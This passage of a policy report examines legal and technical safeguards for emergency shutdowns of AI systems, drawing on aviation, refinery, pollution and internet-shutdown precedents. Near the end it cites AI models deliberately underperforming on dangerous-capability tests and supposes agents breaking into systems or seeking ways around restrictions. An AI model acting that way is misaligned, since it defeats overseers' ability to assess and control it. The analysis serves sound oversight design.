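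### Countries that make chips, and countries that buy them

Trade sanctions give the most power to the few countries that supply advanced chips and the machines for making them. Petrie and colleagues admit that a country able to make its own chips could gradually leave an agreement by producing unlicensed ones, which a country that has to import its chips couldn't do.

Aarne and Petrie suggest dividing production so that no state or bloc can make the chips alone. They note that even now no country has a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips. Dividing production would make it harder for the large producers to leave, but importers would still depend on all of them.

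### Lost keys and older chips

Critics of national kill switches worry that an attacker could take control of them, and a single set of keys for the world's AI chips would be a much bigger target. Anyone who stole the keys could issue unlimited licences. If every copy of the keys were lost, the chips would eventually stop working permanently.

Petrie would keep encrypted backups in several places, use different keys for different batches of chips, and require several parties to cooperate to sign. If signing required three of five key-holders, a thief would have to steal three parts of the key. But losing three parts would also make renewal impossible, so each key-holder would need a backup, and each backup would need guarding.

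None of this covers chips without the hardware. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. If that continued and every new chip had a switch, today's chips would provide half of the total after ten months and an eighth after 30, even if all of them stayed in use. They would still be as powerful as they are now, and better training methods would let their owners do more with them.

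Aarne and Petrie would put older AI chips on an international register and watch for secret stockpiles. Firmware licences might cover some of these chips sooner. For the rest, a shutdown would depend on finding the building and getting someone inside to turn the machines off.

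## What protects against a wrongful or abusive shutdown?

People who hold a shutdown power can stop a dangerous system too late or stop a harmless one without cause. Perez finds both mistakes even with escalators. Washington's transit authority at first kept quiet about its stop buttons because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It put up prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. Boston's transit authority ran a campaign about its buttons after the Somerville death. When the same escalator trapped a second person in July 2026, somebody stopped it within about two minutes.

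British trains deal with pranks differently. Pulling the passenger alarm at a platform applies the brakes, but between stations it only alerts the driver, who decides whether to stop there or continue to the next platform. One operator recorded 219 malicious activations in 2018, and this design keeps them from stranding trains in tunnels. But it also means passengers depend on the driver's reply. On a London Underground train in 2013, passengers in a smoke-filled carriage pulled the alarm, saw no response and couldn't open the doors. About 13 climbed out onto the track.

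### Why each check costs time

Requiring a second signature or a court hearing prevents some mistaken shutdowns, but it also delays justified ones. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how likely the danger is and how much harm each hour of delay would do.

In an example with invented figures, an official thinks there is a 30 percent chance that an attack is coming from a particular hall of servers. The attack does $1 million of damage an hour, and turning off the hall would cost its customers $200,000 an hour. Investigators need six hours to find out whether the hall is responsible.

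If the official waits for the investigators, the delay costs an average of 0.3 × 6 × $1 million, or $1.8 million. Turning off the hall while they work costs the customers 6 × $200,000, or $1.2 million, so it is better to shut down first. If the chance were 10 percent instead of 30, waiting would cost $600,000 on average, and the investigation should come first.

But turning the hall off first makes sense only if somebody then investigates. If a wrongly shut down hall stays off for 60 days, its customers lose $288 million. A quick review limits that loss, so officials can reasonably act on weaker evidence.

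### How other industries divide the power

California changed its rules for oil refineries after a 2012 fire at Chevron's plant in Richmond. Under the state Department of Industrial Relations rule, all refinery workers, including contractors' employees, may refuse a task that could reasonably cause death or serious injury. They may also recommend shutting down all or part of a unit because of a safety hazard. The qualified operator in charge of the unit may order the shutdown.

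The refinery must record both the recommendations and the shutdowns. An operator can reject a recommendation, but investigators can read it after an accident. Refiners sued over the wider rule, and the state proposed amendments as part of a settlement. The California Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board's *Notice of Proposed Action* lists no changes to the shutdown powers.

A data centre could use the same arrangement. A contractor who noticed something odd while replacing disks could recommend a shutdown, and the shift engineer could order it.

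Federal workplace inspectors have less power than the refinery's operator. An inspector who finds an imminent danger can warn the employer and the workers, but only a judge can order the work to stop, at the labor secretary's request. If the judge hasn't heard from the employer, the order can last five days at most. If the secretary arbitrarily fails to seek an order, workers who may be injured can ask a court to make the secretary seek one.

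The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can order a polluter to stop without a judge if a lawsuit would take too long to protect the public. It must first consult state and local authorities and try to confirm its information. The order lasts up to 60 days unless the agency sues before then.

In May 2021 the EPA used this power to halt the Limetree Bay refinery in the US Virgin Islands, which had sprayed oil droplets over nearby homes. The owner, already short of money, announced in June that it was closing the refinery indefinitely and filed for bankruptcy in July. A company with large debts may not survive even a temporary shutdown, which matters for data centres financed with loans against their chips.

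The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has the strongest of these powers. It can ground every aircraft of one type immediately, for as long as it considers necessary.

| Who orders the stop | Trigger | Duration | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator in charge of a refinery unit | A process safety hazard | No limit in the rule | The employer must record it; nobody outside has to approve it |
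| A federal judge, at the labor secretary's request | Imminent danger of death or serious injury at work | Five days without hearing the employer; longer after a hearing | The judge decides before the stop |
| The EPA | Imminent and substantial danger from pollution, when a lawsuit would be too slow | 60 days, unless the agency sues | A federal court, afterwards |
| The FAA | An emergency affecting air safety | No fixed limit | A federal appeals court, if someone petitions within 60 days |

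The FAA approves each aircraft design before anyone may fly it commercially, so it already knows a lot about the machines it grounds. A workplace inspector may be seeing a factory for the first time. An official dealing with a dangerous AI model is in a position closer to the inspector's, because no American agency licenses models. That is a reason to attach a requirement for outside technical advice, or a short time limit, to any power as strong as the FAA's.

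Even people who follow the right procedure can cause a disaster if they don't know what a machine is doing. In July 2013, firefighters responding to a locomotive fire on a parked oil train in Nantes, Quebec, shut off the locomotive's fuel and electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed. The locomotive had been supplying air to the brakes. With the engine off, the air leaked away, and the train rolled more than seven miles into the town of Lac-Mégantic, where the derailment and fire killed 47 people. California's refinery rule reduces this risk by leaving the shutdown order to someone qualified to run the unit. Police officers shutting down a data centre would likewise need one of its engineers with them.

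### The 2010 drilling moratorium

The explosion of the Deepwater Horizon oil rig in April 2010 killed 11 workers and started a months-long spill in the Gulf of Mexico. On May 28 the interior secretary, Ken Salazar, suspended deepwater drilling there for six months. His department may suspend drilling that threatens serious or irreparable harm (Schiff, 2010, *Administrative law and the Deepwater Horizon disaster*). Companies that supplied the rigs, led by Hornbeck Offshore Services, sued.

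On June 22, 2010, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana blocked the moratorium in *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar*. American courts can set aside an agency's decision if it is "arbitrary and capricious", which usually means that the agency hasn't explained how its evidence supports the decision. Judge Martin Feldman criticised the department for imposing a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters" on the assumption that, because one rig had failed, all the others were equally dangerous. He also found that the department's report had misleadingly implied that outside experts supported the moratorium.

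Environmental groups thought the judge had ignored the emergency. The Center for Progressive Reform complained in *Judge’s Injunction Blocking Moratorium on Deepwater Drilling Discounts Statutory Intent* (2010) that he never acknowledged the grave threat the department was trying to prevent. David Guest, a lawyer quoted in Earthjustice's *Court Lifts Moratorium, Green Lights More Deepwater Drilling in the Gulf*, argued that if a 747 crashed, the government could reasonably ground the whole fleet until it knew why.

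Guest's comparison is only partly convincing, because 747s share a design, while the rigs had different equipment, owners and crews. The comparison fits AI models better, because every copy of a model has the same weights and probably the same flaws, so evidence against one copy counts against the others. An order to close every data centre above a certain size would have the same weakness as the drilling moratorium.

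The companies' victory changed little in practice. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit refused to reinstate the moratorium, but Salazar withdrew it and on July 12 issued a new one with a fuller explanation and much the same effect. The appeals court then declined to decide whether the first moratorium had been lawful, because it no longer existed. Feldman held the department in contempt and awarded the companies more than $500,000 in legal fees, but the appeals court reversed that decision in November 2012. ELR's *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar* (2012) reports the court's conclusion that the second moratorium didn't violate the injunction, which had covered only the first.

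The government had lifted the second ban long before, in October 2010. According to research that Perez cites, deepwater permits fell by about 71 percent, rigs left the Gulf and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. It also puts job losses at roughly 60,000, but the economist Joseph Aldy found no fall in overall employment in Louisiana's oil-producing parishes.

A judge can therefore make officials explain a shutdown, and can do so fairly quickly. According to Earthjustice, Feldman ruled five days after the companies asked for an injunction. But an official who loses can issue a better-reasoned order the next day. That is good if the danger is real, but it also means a company may have to win in court several times against an official who simply wants it closed.

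### Suspending an order before the case is over

A company normally has to obey a shutdown order while challenging it. To have the order suspended, the company must usually meet the same four-part test as a hospital seeking a restraining order. In *Nken v. Holder* (2009), a case about suspending orders during an appeal, the Supreme Court held that two parts of the test, the balance of hardship and the public interest, merge when the government is the opponent. A credible claim by officials that a system is dangerous counts against the company under both parts.

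Challenging an export-control order is even harder. The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from "arbitrary and capricious" review, the basis on which the challenge in *Hornbeck* succeeded. In June 2026, Anthropic could have argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers or breached the Constitution, but it probably couldn't have won just by showing that Commerce's reasons were poor.

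The US Constitution generally requires a hearing before the government deprives someone of property, but in an emergency the hearing can come afterwards. In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court let city inspectors seize food without a prior hearing if they considered it rotten, because the owner could sue for damages later. A later hearing protects the owner less if the government keeps its evidence secret.

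*Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) involved a company with Chinese owners that had bought four wind-farm projects near a US Navy site in Oregon. President Obama ordered the company, Ralls, to sell them for reasons of national security. A federal appeals court held that Ralls should have received the unclassified evidence and a chance to answer it, but that it had no right to see the classified evidence.

An American judge can read classified evidence without showing it to the company, but may miss mistakes the company would have noticed. In the UK, a government law officer, such as the attorney general, can appoint a *special advocate*, a lawyer with security clearance who sees the secret evidence and argues for the excluded party. The advocate generally can't discuss that evidence with the party, so in an AI case they would also need an independent technical expert with clearance. Katie Moussouris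 could judge the order against Fable because she had read Amazon's report.

### When can the owner claim compensation?

The US Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use, but an order to stop using property usually doesn't count as taking it. During the Second World War, the government closed gold mines so that miners and equipment could go to more urgent work. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958), the Supreme Court refused the owners compensation because the government hadn't taken possession of the mines. The Court had upheld compensation in *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951), where the government had taken control of a coal mine to prevent a strike.

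By the same reasoning, a government that orders a data centre to turn off its computers would probably owe nothing, even if the order lasted for months. If it took over the computers and used them, it would probably have to pay.

Suing over a mistake is difficult too. In 1989 American food inspectors found traces of cyanide in two Chilean grapes, and the government blocked fruit imports from Chile. Growers sued for their losses, claiming that careless laboratory work had led to the ban. They lost in a federal appeals court in 1995 because the law shields officials' policy judgments from such claims. A data-centre owner suspected because of a faulty forensic report would probably face the same obstacle.

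If the government had to pay for every shutdown, officials might hesitate to order one during a real attack. A right to compensation only when a court finds an order unlawful would deter them less, and would mainly discourage careless orders. Contracts and insurance may cover some of the remaining losses, but a small customer is unlikely to have negotiated that protection.

### Internet shutdowns

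Governments often cut off computer networks. Access Now, a digital-rights organisation, counted 296 internet shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024. Governments have ordered them during wars, protests and elections, and to stop pupils from cheating in exams.

India is a useful test of legal safeguards because it has detailed rules and frequent shutdowns. In August 2019 the government cut off internet access in Kashmir as it removed the region's special constitutional status. Anuradha Bhasin, the executive editor of the *Kashmir Times*, sued because her staff couldn't report or publish normally.

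In *Anuradha Bhasin v. Union of India* (January 2020), the Supreme Court held that officials couldn't suspend the internet indefinitely. Each order had to be necessary and proportionate, and officials had to publish it so that people could challenge it. A review committee had to reconsider it at least every seven working days. But the court told the government to review its own orders rather than restoring the connection itself. Slow mobile internet returned later that month, and full-speed service only in February 2021.

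The ruling gave Indian lawyers a right to see the orders they wanted to challenge, and in late 2020 the government capped each order at 15 days. The number of shutdowns fell, but not by much or consistently:

| Year | Shutdowns in India, by Access Now's count |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 121 |
| 2020 | 109 |
| 2021 | 106 |
| 2022 | 84 |
| 2023 | 116 |
| 2024 | 84 |

These figures can't show how many shutdowns there would have been without the ruling. They also count a shutdown of a few hours in one district the same as one of several months across a state.

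More direct evidence suggests that officials worked around the rules. Access Now recorded 16 back-to-back three-day orders in Jammu and Kashmir in early 2022. Human Rights Watch and the Internet Freedom Foundation reported in 2023 that 11 of the 18 states that had shut down the internet since 2020 had not published their orders. The members of the review committees are senior officials of the same governments that order the shutdowns, so they have little reason to overturn the orders.

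A simpler rule, that the official giving the order must have the legal power to do so, worked better in Zimbabwe. During protests in January 2019, the minister for state security ordered a nationwide internet shutdown. Within a week the High Court ruled that the law gave him no such power, and access returned. The judge could rule on that basis without assessing whether the protests were dangerous. However, a government can get around this rule next time by having a minister with the necessary power give the order.

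Most AI shutdown orders would affect fewer people than turning off a region's internet, and would be based on different evidence. But officials could misuse a vague power over "dangerous" AI in the same way, for instance against a chatbot that criticises the government or a company that has refused to work with the army.

### When someone else takes control of the switch

A lawful shutdown power also creates a target for attackers. Smart electricity meters, for example, let a utility disconnect homes remotely. Utilities mainly wanted this for customers who didn't pay their bills. In *Who controls the off switch?*, Anderson and Fuloria warned that a hostile government could use the same switches to cut off a whole country's homes without attacking a power station.

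Having many remote switches is dangerous because one stolen key or faulty update may trigger them all. Britain's smart-meter system limits this risk by holding certain commands for review when there are unusually many of them. A national AI shutdown system could similarly let an order to stop one server hall through immediately but require confirmation through a separate channel for an order to stop 50 data centres.

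In December 2015, hackers took over the remote controls of three Ukrainian electricity companies and opened circuit breakers, cutting off power to about 225,000 customers. Staff restored power within hours, mostly by going to substations and operating the equipment by hand. If a data centre can be shut down remotely, its staff should likewise be able to restart it manually after confirming that the order was false.

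Attackers can also target safety systems. In 2017 investigators found malware in a Saudi petrochemical plant that could reprogram the controllers responsible for emergency shutdowns. An attacker could have used it to prevent a shutdown when the plant needed one. The malware accidentally triggered a shutdown, which led to its discovery.

An AI agent may help an impostor shut it down. Perez describes an agent that deleted its files, handed over its administrative privileges and shut itself down because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. A stop command therefore needs proof of who sent it, and the agent shouldn't check that proof itself.

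### How the Boeing 737 MAX returned to service

A shutdown order should explain how the shutdown can end, and aviation has the clearest procedure for this. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX on March 13, 2019, three days after its second fatal crash and before investigators had established the cause. China had grounded it on March 11 and the European regulator on March 12. The FAA's order took effect immediately, except that aircraft already in the air could finish their flights.

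The main problem was software that could repeatedly push the aircraft's nose down because of a false reading from one sensor. Boeing rewrote it to compare two sensors and limited how far it could move the nose. The FAA tested the changes, published its proposed requirements for public comment, and lifted the 20-month ban on November 18, 2020.

Lifting the ban didn't immediately return any aircraft to service. Airlines first had to install the new software, make the other required changes to each aircraft, and give their pilots new training. Foreign regulators made their own decisions. Europe's regulator approved the aircraft in January 2021, but Chinese airlines didn't resume passenger flights with it until January 2023.

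The order that grounded the MAX had no end date, because the planes could return only after proof that Boeing had fixed the danger. The FAA can also ground part of a fleet. In January 2024, after a panel blew out of a 737-9 in flight, the FAA grounded the 171 aircraft with the same kind of panel and let each one return after an inspection. The first were flying again in about three weeks.

Engineers can sometimes make a machine safe without knowing exactly why it failed. The FAA grounded the Boeing 787 in January 2013 after two incidents with its lithium-ion batteries. Investigators never established for certain why the batteries failed, but Boeing redesigned them and put each one in a steel case that could contain a fire. The FAA let the aircraft fly again that spring.

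The same approach could work for an AI agent. If nobody can explain why it broke into another company's systems, its operator could restart it without internet access or the credentials it used. But unlike a battery in its case, a capable agent might look for ways around these restrictions. Perez also cites experiments in which AI models deliberately did badly on tests of dangerous abilities. A successful restart test is therefore weaker evidence about a model than about an aircraft.

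A restart test for AI should rely partly on evidence the model can't influence, such as network records from a separate system and proof that staff have revoked the model's credentials. The operator could then restore access in stages, starting with a small group of users, and stop again if the problem returned. Someone independent should judge the results. The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the original certification work on the 737 MAX, and congressional investigators later criticised this.

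### Safeguards before and after an urgent shutdown

Perez wants each emergency order to include its reasons and the conditions for restarting, and to expire after a short period unless officials justify it again. Perez also wants those affected to get a prompt review. Experience in other industries supports these proposals, and a few others that officials and companies need to put in place before an emergency.

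| Safeguard | Evidence for it | When it can operate |
|---|---|---|
| Named decision-maker | A Zimbabwean court ended a shutdown because the wrong minister had ordered it | Before |
| Stated trigger | The first drilling moratorium failed because its reasons didn't fit its scope | Before; a court can check the reasons after |
| Narrowest effective stop | The FAA grounded only the 737-9s with the suspect panel | Before, if someone has mapped what depends on each system |
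| Time limit | The EPA has to sue if it wants an order to last beyond 60 days | The law sets it before; it takes effect after |
| Preserved evidence | California refineries must record recommendations and shutdowns | From the moment of the stop |
| Prompt independent review | Indian committees made up of officials did little to reduce shutdowns | After, unless the danger allows time for a hearing |
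| Restart test | Each 737 MAX needed specific changes before it could fly | People can draft it before, but apply it only after |

In an urgent case, only the first three protect against a wrongful order before it takes effect. They needn't cause much delay if the law already names the official and the trigger, and the operator has a tested plan for stopping one system without shutting down the whole data centre. A deputy should have the same authority when the official is unreachable. The official can give reasons in a few written sentences with the order and add the details the next day.

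If there is time, a judge should hear both sides before a shutdown. There is always time before decommissioning a data centre, and usually before halting a training run that has shown no sign of escaping its controls. But if an agent is hacking hospitals, the official should be able to stop it before the hearing.

Evidence is easiest to lose in the first hour, so responders should save what they safely can and keep the logs out of the agent's reach. The owner needs this evidence to show that the order was a mistake, and the government needs it just as much to defend the order.

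A time limit offers little protection if officials can freely renew the order. India's 15-day cap didn't prevent long shutdowns because officials could keep issuing new orders. A renewal should require new evidence and the approval of a judge or another body that doesn't answer to the official who gave the first order. If the order isn't renewed by the deadline, the owner should be allowed to restart.

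That last rule could let a dangerous system restart if a court is slow or the government misses the deadline. An exception could keep one identified model or agent off for a few more days while the rest of the data centre restarts. The official would still have to explain the delay to the court, and the owner would know the date of the next hearing.
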